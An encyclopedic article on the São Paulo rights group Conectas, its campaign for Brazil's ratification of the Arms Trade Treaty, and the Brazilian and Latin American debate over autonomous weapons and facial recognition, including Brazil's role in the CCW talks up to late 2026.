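# Conectas Direitos Humanos and Brazilian advocacy against autonomous weapons and surveillance

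## Conectas and its work on Brazil's arms policy

Conectas Direitos Humanos (Conectas Human Rights) is a non-governmental organisation in São Paulo. It works on human rights in Brazil and, through the United Nations and partner groups, elsewhere in Latin America, Africa and Asia. For years it pressed Brazil's government to control and disclose its arms exports, and it has published research on police use of facial recognition. This work is part of a wider Brazilian debate about weapons and cameras that act on data about people. Other groups do much of the work in that debate, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, leads on autonomous weapons.

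Once activated, an autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human decisions. An example is a drone that circles an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank, without a pilot picking each target. Governments discuss such weapons mainly in Geneva, under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks began in 2014, and since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all member states. CCW members decide by consensus, so one state can block a rule that all the others want.

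Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and measures how closely they resemble those of other faces. A police force that scans a street first loads a watch list, a set of stored faces of people it wants to find. The software gives each passing face a similarity score against each face on the list. If a score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets, the system reports a match and an officer decides what to do. A lower threshold misses fewer wanted people but produces more false matches, in which the two images show different people. Larger crowds also produce more false matches. Software that wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000 will produce about ten false matches in a crowd of 100,000, and if only two people in that crowd are on the watch list, most matches will be false.

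### The organisation and its methods

Malak El-Chichini Poppovic, an Egyptian economist who had worked for the UN refugee agency, and Oscar Vilhena Vieira, a Brazilian lawyer, founded Conectas in 2001. Vilhena had earlier been secretary of a commission that investigated abuses in Brazilian places of detention. In *C20* (2022), a book for Conectas' twentieth anniversary, he recalls faxing information to large foreign organisations, which turned it into polished reports and used them to raise money. The Brazilian groups that supplied the information gained little skill or standing of their own. He and Poppovic wanted an international organisation based in the South. A director at the Ford Foundation in New York told them to look for funds in Brazil, and Vilhena asked him whether a zip code defined an international organisation. Conectas' first funding came from the UN Foundation.

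Conectas' first activity was a week-long colloquium for young activists in May 2001. According to the organisation's *Our History*, it did not take institutional shape until 2004.

Conectas had 40 staff and an income of R$29.4 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025). Theo Dias presides over its nine-member deliberative council, which includes both founders, and a separate three-member committee handles audit. Camila Asano is executive director. The firm BDO audits the accounts, which carry the legal name Associação Direitos Humanos em Rede, as in Conectas' *Financial statements as of December 31, 2023* (2024). Funders in 2024 included the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations, the Oak Foundation, Luminate, the Dutch embassy and individual donors. Vilhena says Conectas relies on foundations because public money in Brazil built up groups that deliver human-rights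 services rather than groups that question the state.

Conectas divides its work into three programmes. One covers institutional violence, meaning police, prisons and drug policy. Another covers socio-environmental rights, including Indigenous land and slave labour. The third covers democracy and the human rights movement, and within it Conectas has also raised concerns about artificial intelligence and privacy. Conectas does not mention arms exports in describing its 2024 activities. Its arms work grew out of a foreign policy programme that dates from 2005, and most of the records of that work are from 2013 to 2018.

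Conectas took up litigation before foreign policy. It says that from 2003 to 2008 it inspected more than 70% of São Paulo's juvenile detention units and filed almost a hundred lawsuits for young people who had suffered violence in them. It later became a frequent *amicus curiae* (an outside party that submits arguments in a case) at the Supreme Federal Court. In 2024 it was following 130 cases.

Conectas also works through the UN, where it obtained consultative status in 2006, which lets it formally attend meetings and submit documents. Its then director, Lucia Nader, told ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports rights defenders, that she also valued the status as a mark of credibility (*Lucia Nader, Executive Director of Conectas Brazil*). In 2024 Conectas made nine speeches at the UN Human Rights Council and sent four urgent appeals to international bodies. It has also kept permanent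 representatives in Geneva, jointly with an Argentine and a Chilean group, and in Brasília, close to Congress and the ministries.

Poppovic describes a 2009 prison case in which Conectas combined these methods. Espírito Santo, a state north of Rio de Janeiro, was holding prisoners in shipping containers that reached 50°C. Conectas formed an alliance with local groups and wrote to the president, who did not reply. It then sent a dossier to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and organised an event in Geneva, but still got no answer. The state began to act only when the journalist Elio Gaspari published a column about the coming UN event, and it closed the container cells. Poppovic concluded that nothing would have changed without a great deal of publicity.

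Conectas also demands written explanations from officials. It once asked federal prosecutors to question the foreign ministry about Brazil's abstention on a UN resolution on North Korea, and in later letters on arms it asked the government where ratification stood. Conectas publishes *Sur*, an international human rights journal it launched in 2004 in Portuguese, English and Spanish.

### Arms as foreign policy

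The fullest statement of Conectas' case on arms appeared in that journal. In *Arms as Foreign Policy*, Asano and Nascimento (2015) begin from the idea that foreign policy is public policy like any other, so Congress and citizens should be able to see it, influence it and hold someone to account for it. Brazil's constitution gives this a legal basis by requiring that the "prevalence of human rights" govern the country's international relations. At the time, Camila Asano coordinated Conectas' foreign policy programme and Jefferson Nascimento was its adviser, so the article is the organisation's own argument, not an outside assessment.

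They then describe Brazil as both a large producer and a large victim of small arms, such as revolvers and pistols. In 2012 the country exported an average of US$1.024 million worth of them a day, and firearms killed nearly 116 people a day in Brazil, more than 42,000 over the year. Firearm deaths rose by 387% between 1980 and 2012, and by 463% among people aged 15 to 29. Brazil was the world's fourth largest exporter of small arms, and its industry grew out of the military dictatorship's development policies of the 1970s.

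The daily figures are striking together, but they don't show that exports cause deaths in Brazil, since a pistol that stays with a buyer abroad kills nobody in São Paulo. Asano and Nascimento connect the two by claiming that a poorly regulated international trade feeds armed violence, partly because guns leak from legal buyers to criminals. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but their argument about secrecy does not depend on it.

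That argument concerns the National Export Policy for Military Equipment (PNEMEM, in its Portuguese initials), which the dictatorship wrote in 1974 and classified. Later governments updated it without making it public. Asano and Nascimento argue that a secret export policy is incompatible with democracy. For example, in a case reported by the investigative news outlet Agência Pública (2012), protesters in Bahrain said that security forces had used Brazilian tear gas on them. The manufacturer, Condor, denied exporting to Bahrain but said it sold to other countries in the region, which it would not name. Although the foreign and defence ministries approve every Brazilian arms export, outsiders could not trace how the gas got there.

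Asano and Nascimento describe Brazil's part in the negotiation of the Arms Trade Treaty as "tentative". Argentina, Costa Rica and Mexico led in the region. Brazil signed the treaty promptly in June 2013 but had not ratified it by August 2015, when the first conference of member states met in Cancún. Because it was only a signatory, Brazil had no part in choosing the seat of the treaty's secretariat, setting the funding rules or deciding the format of national reports on arms transfers.

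The bilateral example is Mozambique, where a civil war had killed nearly a million people by 1992 and fighting resumed in 2013 between the government and the opposition party RENAMO. On 22 October 2013, Brazil's foreign ministry expressed concern and called for dialogue. Three days later, the executive asked Congress for permission to give the Mozambican air force three T-27 Tucano aircraft. The defence ministry had written the justification in May, before the crisis deepened. It argued that Brazil had newer planes, that the old ones cost too much to maintain, and that the gift would strengthen relations. *Armas como política exterior* (Asano and Nascimento, 2015), the Spanish version of the article, points out in its notes that the Tucano is a trainer that can also carry up to 1,000 kg of weapons.

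Brazil had made at least six such donations since 2005, all to Bolivia, Paraguay or Ecuador. In 2014 Celso Amorim, then defence minister, gave senators a commercial reason for this donation. Other countries do the same, he said: "donate the Tucano and afterwards, perhaps, sell the Super Tucano", the newer model. Angola and Burkina Faso had already bought Super Tucanos.

Conectas and the Mozambican Human Rights League objected that the request, unlike earlier Brazilian donations, did not specify how the planes would be used. They raised this with the members of Congress handling the bill. Davi Alcolumbre, the deputy responsible for it, cited both organisations when he proposed an amendment restricting the aircraft "exclusively for pilot instruction and training activities". This is the clearest evidence of influence in the article, since the organisations' concern passed almost directly into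 draft law. The gain was still modest, because the proposed restriction included no means of checking what Mozambique did with the planes, and the donation was still awaiting approval in December 2015.

Asano and Nascimento draw on these cases to advise other organisations. They recommend using Congress as a check on the executive, because it must approve treaties and gifts of military equipment, and seeking public hearings and ministers' testimony. They also suggest dividing work within a network, so that no group has to cover everything, and listening to partners on the ground, who see dangers early. Contact with Mozambicans let Conectas act soon after the donation process began. Asano and Nascimento admit that working through Congress is difficult, because members often take little interest in foreign policy and party rivalry can overshadow an issue.

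### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 April 2013 with 154 votes in favour, sets common rules for international transfers of conventional weapons, from handguns to warships. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the buyer will use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Article 7 requires the exporter to assess every other sale for the risk of serious human rights violations, among other harms. Article 13 requires members to report on their transfers every year. The treaty governs who may receive a weapon but has no rule on how a weapon selects its target, so states discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere.

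Conectas campaigned for ratification with Amnesty International, Dhesarme, Instituto Igarapé and Instituto Sou da Paz. The five groups formed the Coalition for Responsible Arms Exportation, whose members Conectas listed in 2018.

Part of the delay was procedural. A treaty passes through the foreign ministry and the president's advisers before the president sends it to Congress, as Instituto Sou da Paz's *Processo de internalização do Tratado sobre o Comércio de Armas no Brasil* (2014) sets out. But Conectas complained that the foreign ministry needed eight months just to translate the text, and Congress received it only seventeen months after signature.

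At the second conference of member states, in Geneva in August 2016, the government hinted at its own reservations. Brazil's envoy, Neil Benevides, said of the annual reports that the treaty had to respect sovereign national decisions and the "sensitive aspects" of the arms trade. Article 13 partly supports his position, since it lets states omit commercially sensitive and national-security information from their reports. Conectas (2016) called the delegation apathetic and noted that none of its six members attended a meeting to which civil society groups had invited the region's delegates.

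The bill then stalled in the lower house's public security committee. Lincoln Portela, its rapporteur (the deputy who reports on a bill to the committee), took it over in May 2016 and produced nothing for fifteen months. He said he was waiting for a public statement from the defence minister, although the ministries of defence, justice and foreign relations had jointly backed the treaty since 2014. The Igarapé Institute's *The Trouble With Brazil's Expanding Arms Trade* blamed politicians with gun-lobby support for stonewalling. The UN's disarmament office had given an assurance in 2013 that the treaty would not affect domestic arms sales or the right to bear arms, as Agência Brasil (2022) recalled. There was also an economic interest. The head of the defence industry's association told the Senate in 2015 that his sector generated ten reais for every one invested.

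The campaigners continued their pressure by publicising embarrassing cases. Conectas (2017) cited a UN report indicating that the Brazilian manufacturer Taurus had shipped 8,000 guns to Yemen through a major arms trafficker, about three months before an embargo on the country began. It added that Brazil had ranked 43rd of 53 countries in a 2014 index of arms-trade transparency by the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. In June 2017 the treaty's president, the Finnish diplomat Klaus Korhonen, visited Brasília to urge ratification.

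At a public hearing on 28 June 2017, the defence minister, Raul Jungmann, said in answer to a deputy's question that his ministry supported the treaty. Conectas' *No excuses* (2017) recounts that the coalition wrote to Portela to say this settled his doubt. Portela submitted a favourable report on 23 August, and Conectas' *Closer to ratification* (2017) quoted him calling the treaty "an essentially humanitarian measure".

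The Senate approved the Arms Trade Treaty on 8 February 2018. Conectas' *Congress approves Arms Trade Treaty* reported that Brazilian manufacturers had sold US$476 million of arms to seventy countries in 2017, with more than US$195 million, or about 41%, going to Saudi Arabia, which was then fighting in Yemen. Totals by country were public, but the government withheld the details of the sales on grounds of national security. Nascimento called that argument groundless, because only transparency could keep Brazilian weapons from notorious rights violators. He also said that Brazil would now have to explain its reasons for selling to a country like Saudi Arabia, but the treaty requires member states to assess the risk of each export and report on their transfers, not to publish their reasoning.

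The coalition next wrote to the presidency and the foreign ministry, asking that Brazil ratify the treaty before 22 May so that it could take part fully in that August's conference in Tokyo. The government did not ratify until 14 August, six days before the conference opened, and the treaty took effect for Brazil on 12 November 2018, as the United Nations recorded in the notice *Brazil* (2018).

It is hard to tell how much of this was Conectas' doing. The Igarapé Institute's *Advancing changes in international arms regulation* described the institute's own four years of pressure on Congress. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Brazilian Senate approves the Ratification of the ATT* (2018) credited the network's members in both houses with "decisive contributions". Three ministries had also wanted the treaty since 2014. The best evidence for the coalition's influence is that Portela reported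 within two months of Jungmann's statement and five weeks after the news of the coalition's letter, though Korhonen and the minister were also pressing for this.

The treaty became part of domestic law four years later, by a decree of 15 August 2022. The foreign ministry said then that Brazil already had a consolidated export control system that allowed it to comply with the treaty, under a policy established by Decree 9607 in December 2018. Decree 9607 is public, which addresses the complaint about secret rules. Conectas had also asked for detailed information on the sales, but the ministry did not commit to publishing it in its announcement.

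## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons in Brazil and Latin America

Two of the groups that campaigned with Conectas for the Arms Trade Treaty, Amnesty International and Dhesarme, also belong to Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations formed this coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly the next year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and it now has its own secretariat in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* puts the coalition's membership at 301 organisations in 76 countries.

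### The demand and the case for it

The coalition began by calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any state built them. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its coordinator at the time. Her *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), an account of the second CCW meeting on the subject, treated a ban on building these weapons and a requirement to keep meaningful human control as two forms of the same rule.

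Campaigners now demand a treaty that would prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control, as well as any system that targets people. It would regulate other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Such a treaty could still allow a ship's defence against incoming missiles, but it would ban a drone that searches for people to attack, however accurate the drone was.

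States are far from agreeing on that second prohibition. In March 2025 Stop Killer Robots complained that it was missing from the "rolling text", the draft elements that the chair of the Geneva talks keeps revising. The coalition still urged states to turn the text into law. By November 2025 a group of 46 states considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil had spoken for the group that September. Such negotiations could produce a treaty without the second prohibition, which is the coalition's most ambitious rule.

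Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which the coalition also issued in Portuguese, divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components. The decision-making components cover what the operator knows about the weapon and its surroundings, and whether there is time to think. The technological components require the weapon to behave predictably and allow someone to intervene. The operational components limit the weapon to a certain area, period and type of target. An operator who approves a strike on a screen every few seconds has a formal veto but lacks the time to think that the decision-making components require.

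Campaigners' deepest objection is about dignity. A soldier about to shoot can recognise the other person as a person and hold back, but a weapon that compares sensor readings with a stored pattern cannot, however good its sensors are. In 2018 Human Rights Watch based a legal version of this argument on the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects civilians and combatants where no specific treaty does. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause's two standards, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty.

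Their objection about bias is more technical. An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will trigger an attack. For a tank, the profile can use shape, heat and engine noise. Nothing as distinctive separates a fighter from a civilian, so a profile for people has to use substitutes such as age, sex, clothing, movement or an object in the hand. Errors then fall mostly on civilians who share those features. Engineers can measure and reduce this bias, but they would need test data that resembles the next war, especially the people who live where it is fought.

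Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that programmers, manufacturers and commanders could all escape liability for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. A commander who did not foresee the particular strike may have had neither, and a programmer is even further removed from it. At the CCW meeting of April 2016, the researcher Jai Galliott argued that people could keep meaningful control without taking part in the decision to use lethal force, provided that states had a mechanism for holding designers and engineers to account (Wareham 2016, *Report on Activities*). Such a mechanism would narrow the accountability gap, though no state has shown how a court would apply it.

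The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for the other side at the first CCW meeting in May 2014. Wareham (2014) recounts in *Report on Activities* that Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said that robots, if properly developed, could behave more ethically than soldiers and save civilian lives. Soldiers do panic and take revenge, so robots have to be compared with real armies, not ideal ones. But Arkin also said that nobody should deploy such weapons until they could comply with humanitarian law, and he supported a moratorium. He disagrees with the campaigners mainly about what to do if the machines work. The arguments from bias and perhaps accountability would then weaken, and the case for a ban on targeting people would rest mainly on the dignity argument.

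The United States delegation objected to the terms of the debate in 2014, saying that weapons do not make decisions because they match inputs against criteria that people have set. That is a fair description of the software, and it strengthens the claim that people remain responsible. But it leaves open how much a person must know about a particular target when setting the criteria, which campaigners want the law to specify.

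### Nash on weapons and inequality

Conectas gave the campaign a platform in 2015, when its journal *Sur* published a group of articles on arms and human rights. One was by Thomas Nash, director of Article 36, a British organisation that belongs to Stop Killer Robots. He had earlier coordinated the campaign that led to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. In *Tecnologias da violência e desigualdade global* ("Technologies of violence and global inequality"), Nash (2015) argued that rich states dominate the supply of weapons and the meetings meant to control them, while poorer states suffer most of the harm.

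He compared the twenty largest arms exporters of 2014 with the twenty largest importers, leaving out importers that were also on the first list. The exporters had a combined GDP of about $51.7 trillion and the importers about $6.7 trillion. GDP per head was $38,700 for the exporters and $12,954 for the importers. He used data on meetings that Article 36 had collected from thirteen disarmament processes between 2010 and 2014. The poorer a country was, the less likely it was to attend, hold a post or speak. In the specialised sessions of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on average only 1% of its poorest members made a statement.

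Nash also doubted that states could be trusted to review their own weapons. His organisation is named after Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. He wrote that few states do this and that those that do publish little. He asked whether any state would have developed cluster bombs under proper scrutiny, and cited research on parts of Pakistan where children feared blue skies because drones were more likely to strike on clear days. The United States and the United Kingdom had presented weapons reviews as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons, but Nash thought an honest review would itself lead to a ban.

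Nash's figures describe the trade in large conventional weapons well. They describe small arms less well, because Brazil was among the states that regularly reported exports worth $100 million or more a year, and many of the biggest importers were rich. He had no data on autonomous weapons, since states were still saying that none existed, and he relied on history to predict that they would widen the gap. At the 2016 meeting, the researcher Collin Koh partly supported him, finding that most nations would be unable to afford autonomous systems at sea. Cheap drones, however, could let poorer states and armed groups buy a capability that only rich armies had before. That would weaken Nash's forecast about who owns the weapons, but not his point about who gets hurt, because wars would still take place mainly in poorer countries.

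### Conectas and the Brazilian campaigners

Apart from publishing Nash, Conectas seems not to have worked on this issue. There is no known record of it joining Stop Killer Robots, issuing a statement on autonomous weapons or attending the CCW talks. A 2018 copy of the coalition's membership list names Dhesarme as the only Brazilian member. The delegation lists that Wareham published for 2014 and 2016 include no Brazilian organisation, though Latin American campaigners first attended the talks in 2015. These records do not rule out a later or unpublicised membership, but Conectas' documented work on weapons in those years was about exports and the Arms Trade Treaty.

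Individuals did much of the early work. Stop Killer Robots (2017) named Denise Garcia, Gustavo Vieira and Cristian Wittmann as its representatives for Brazil in a letter asking the country's foreign minister to support a ban. Garcia had published an article against the weapons in *Foreign Affairs* just before the 2014 meeting. She attended the 2014 and 2016 meetings with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and spoke at the 2016 meeting as an invited expert.

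Dhesarme also seeks support in Brazil's Congress. In 2025 the deputy Aliel Machado signed the coalition's parliamentary pledge, one of 41 legislators in eight countries to do so that year. *The Expansion of the Debate on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Rodriguez and Martins, 2023) described the turn to parliaments as a new phase of the campaign in Portuguese- and Spanish-speaking countries, after years of awareness work by local associations. The pledge is not binding, but early supporters in Congress could matter later because Congress would have to approve any treaty that Brazil signed. One uncooperative deputy held up the Arms Trade Treaty there for fifteen months.

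### Building a regional coalition

Much of the regional structure came from older campaigns against landmines and gun violence. SEHLAC, a network whose Spanish name means Human Security in Latin America and the Caribbean, has coordinated organisations on armed violence since 2008 and sits on the coalition's steering committee, where the Colombian Campaign Against Landmines represents it. Its delegate Camilo Serna was in Geneva in 2016. In 2025 the two organisations worked with the Organization of American States on a four-hour seminar in Bogotá for Colombian legislators and their staff.

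TEDIC, a digital rights organisation in Asunción, joined the campaign in 2020, according to its *Stop Killer Robots*. Its methods are more cultural than SEHLAC's. In 2025 it turned its office into a temporary museum of AI and automated violence for more than 200 visitors, and it credits this and related activities with winning another Paraguayan signature for the pledge. TEDIC's *Expanding Frontiers for the Stop Killer Robots Campaign* describes a Dhesarme event at UNILA, a university in the Brazilian border city of Foz do Iguaçu, where TEDIC showed an exhibition on digital dehumanisation.

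The coalition held its international meeting in Buenos Aires in February 2020, with the Argentine campaigner María Pía Devoto as host. Notife's *Buenos Aires* reported that the speakers included the winner of the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize and a programmer who had left Google because of her suspicions about the purpose of an AI project she was working on.

Two larger gatherings took place in Costa Rica in February 2023. At one, 68 campaigners from 29 countries held the coalition's first in-person global conference since the pandemic, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). The other was a conference of governments on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, the first for any region. FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican foundation for peace and democracy, was a member of the coalition.

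More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué there. They agreed to work together to urgently negotiate a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, as the coalition demands. The communiqué is a political declaration that sets no deadline and creates no legal duty. Its most practical element was the governments' decision to work in forums outside the CCW, where talks had stalled. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed that decision.

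The UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, was the obvious alternative. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last with 164 votes in favour. In May 2025, 96 states attended consultations in New York. But in its 2025 resolution the Assembly sent the work back to the CCW and asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

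Latin American states then tried to start negotiations in Geneva. In October 2026 Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined four other countries in proposing 25 days of treaty talks during 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Halfway through the CCW's review conference that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026) concluded in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states serious about a treaty would have to go elsewhere.

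Nash noted in 2015 that some poorer states value consensus because it gives them a veto in forums that richer states dominate. In 2026 the same rule protected Russia and the United States from a majority that included much of Latin America. Campaigners have a precedent for leaving the CCW, since governments concluded the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside it after talks within it had failed. A treaty that Russia and the United States did not join would not bind them, so it could affect their weapons only through stigma and pressure from other states.

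### From surveillance to weapons

Human Rights Watch quotes the coalition's definition of digital dehumanisation as a process that reduces people to data points, which others then use to make decisions or take actions that harm them. The coalition opposes automated killing in policing and border control as well as in war, and Amnesty International UK has the same concern about software that uses data to predict crime.

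In its 2025 annual report, the coalition described this as a "pipeline of harm". Personal data is collected without informed consent and misused for control, then algorithms use it to target individuals, and the pipeline ends with autonomous weapons. The coalition has therefore widened its mandate to cover AI systems that help people select targets, but it says it does not seek to be the expert at every stage.

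Facial recognition and weapons that target people both compare sensor data about a person with a stored pattern and count a close enough resemblance as a match, so such weapons would share the problem of false matches in large crowds. A government that holds faces, addresses and phone data for policing could also use those records to compile a target list.

The stronger evidence for a pipeline comes from decision-support systems. The coalition points to Lavender and Habsora, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to help select targets. Journalists have reported that Lavender scores people using surveillance data to mark suspected militants. If so, personal data did lead to lethal attacks. But officers approved the strikes, so Lavender falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover it. This is a good reason for the coalition's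 wider mandate, but it also makes autonomous weapons seem less like the inevitable end of the pipeline.

Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals and drones that attack tanks, classify objects and need no personal data. The pipeline describes weapons that target people, which the coalition wants to prohibit, much better than the weapons it would regulate. Consent is also an odd test for much of the sequence, because police do not ask suspects for permission to look for them, and armies do not ask enemy soldiers. It is better to ask whether a law allows the data to be used and who can challenge that use.

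Facial recognition and autonomous weapons differ most in what follows a match. An autonomous weapon is designed to attack without a person first checking for errors, whereas after a facial recognition alert, an officer can look at the person, ask for identification and let them go. The stop may still be humiliating or violent, and officers may trust the machine too much, but they have a chance to correct a mistaken match before the worst harm occurs.

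States also used files to repress people long before AI. TEDIC's *Re(x)sistentes à Desuminazação Digital* (2024), the Portuguese text for its exhibition, linked digital dehumanisation to Paraguay's "Archives of Terror", the police records that helped the Stroessner dictatorship track, detain and torture people without any algorithm. The comparison supports the coalition's warning about what governments can do with records on their citizens, but it also suggests that unchecked power over those records is as much of a danger as automation. A CCW protocol would not limit that power, because the convention covers armed conflict. Limits on police cameras in São Paulo or Asunción have to come from national law and the courts.

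## Brazil's government on autonomous weapons, and where campaigners disagree

Brazil has taken part in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons since they began, and it has called for a treaty since at least 2018. It disagrees with campaigners mainly about where to negotiate the treaty and what the treaty should forbid. Brazil's own forces are also at issue, because the artificial intelligence bill now before Congress would largely exempt them.

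### From the first talks to the chair

At the first CCW meeting in May 2014, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, chaired the session on ethical and sociological issues. Brazil also attended the 2015 and 2016 meetings and backed the creation of the Group of Governmental Experts, but campaigners were still asking what outcome Brazil wanted. In April 2017 Stop Killer Robots wrote to the foreign minister, Aloysio Nunes, asking for a written account of Brazil's policy and for Brazil to join the nineteen states that then supported a pre-emptive ban.

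In the letter, the coalition also raised Brazil's debt to the CCW. Brazil owed $238,906, or 42% of the $564,698 owed by all member states, and had last paid its dues in 2010. The coalition warned that the arrears would probably force the cancellation of the new expert group's November session. Instead, the August session was cancelled for lack of funds, and the group first met in November. Brazil had supported creating the group, but its unpaid dues contributed to the delay.

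In August 2018 Brazil, Austria and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. In February 2020 Brazil's foreign ministry and navy held a one-day seminar on autonomous weapons at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro. The speakers included officials from the United States, Russia and China, a Red Cross lawyer, a Stop Killer Robots campaigner and a representative of Brazil's defence industry. FUNAG, a foundation attached to the foreign ministry, published the proceedings as *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). In them Ambassador Alessandro Candeas, who headed the ministry's defence department, wrote that Brazil "favors a new protocol to the CCW". He wanted it to balance defence needs and technological progress with humanitarian aims. Brazil had also sent the expert group two papers, one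 on the steps towards a protocol and one proposing working definitions of autonomous weapons and human control.

Brazil chaired the group in 2022 and 2023. In *Um novo momento para a discussão de Sistemas de Armas Autônomas*, the Brazilian scholars Barbosa and Macedo (2022) saw little progress in the final report of the July 2022 session but a significant improvement in the quality of the discussion. By the end of Brazil's term, the group had agreed by consensus on a framework that combined prohibitions and regulations. The framework was not a draft treaty, which the group had no mandate to write.

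In late 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Brazil voted in favour, but its explanation was rather cautious (Brazil, 2023). It thought the Geneva talks "might benefit from fresher views", and it wanted to wait for the CCW's November meeting before deciding what should follow. That meeting gave the experts up to 20 days over two years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate, and blamed a handful of major military powers for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block one.

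### Asking for negotiations

In 2025 Brazil began to gather support for a mandate. It worked with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland to draft a joint statement on the rolling text, which it delivered in Geneva that September on behalf of 42 states. The states called the text a work in progress but a sufficient basis for negotiations, and said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the coalition's research team, Automated Decision Research, tracks the statement's progress. Brazil delivered an updated version for 47 states in September 2026, and by then 76 states had supported negotiating on the basis of the text. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

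Brazil's own statements went further than the joint one, which did not specify that the instrument should be binding. In October 2025 Brazil told the First Committee that "meaningful human control and oversight" must always govern the use of force, and that accountability for life-and-death decisions "cannot be delegated to algorithms". A month later Brazil's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW repeated its commitment to a legally binding instrument, but also praised the rolling text for developing "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This standard is looser than the campaigners' because a state could argue that very little control is appropriate in some contexts. Brazil may have accepted the phrase because, as it noted, the wording was gaining broad support.

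The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards treaty talks. According to Løvold, American and Russian delegates had removed or weakened provisions that most states supported before the text was agreed. In October, Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that states negotiate a protocol during 2027.

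A slower plan soon replaced theirs as the basis for discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, suggested fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The article does not give Brazil's vote, but Brazil had proposed such negotiations two weeks earlier.

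The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, names Brazil among the seven states that led the push for a treaty within a year. A clear majority at first backed the 2028 plan, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states still dispute.

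Løvold recounts that during the last night the pro-treaty states gave up a definite protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The majority did keep a timetable. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Países vão negociar regulamentação de robôs assassinos até 2028*, that the states committed to drawing up new rules within two years. But Russia and the United States can each still veto whatever the next round produces.

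### The CCW or another forum

Stop Killer Robots had itself asked for a new CCW protocol in its 2017 letter, but by 2025 it was urging states to meet again in New York under the General Assembly and wanted negotiations to begin immediately "with all those who are willing". Latin American governments had already agreed in the Belén Communiqué to work in other forums as well. Brazil kept asking for negotiations within the CCW, even though it regretted in its 2025 working paper that procedural disputes had kept the convention's annual meeting from any substantive discussion for the third year in a row.

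Brazil's handling of cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, helps to explain this loyalty. In 2007 Norway and other states began negotiating a ban outside the CCW, in the Oslo Process, and Brazil did not take part. Brazil said in 2023 that a parallel process was inconsistent with strengthening the CCW, and that the resulting treaty was discriminatory. The treaty allows munitions with certain sophisticated mechanisms, which only a few countries with advanced defence industries make. Brazil fears, in other words, that a smaller group of states will write rules that suit their own industries.

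The exemption does exist, but the CCW talks that Brazil preferred collapsed in 2011 without producing a protocol. Brazil had maintained that the protocol under discussion would lead to a gradual ban on cluster munitions, a claim that the Monitor, a research project that tracks the ban, called false. Brazilian companies had made and exported cluster munitions, so the government also had an industrial reason to prefer a slower process. More than a hundred states have joined the treaty that Brazil refused to help write.

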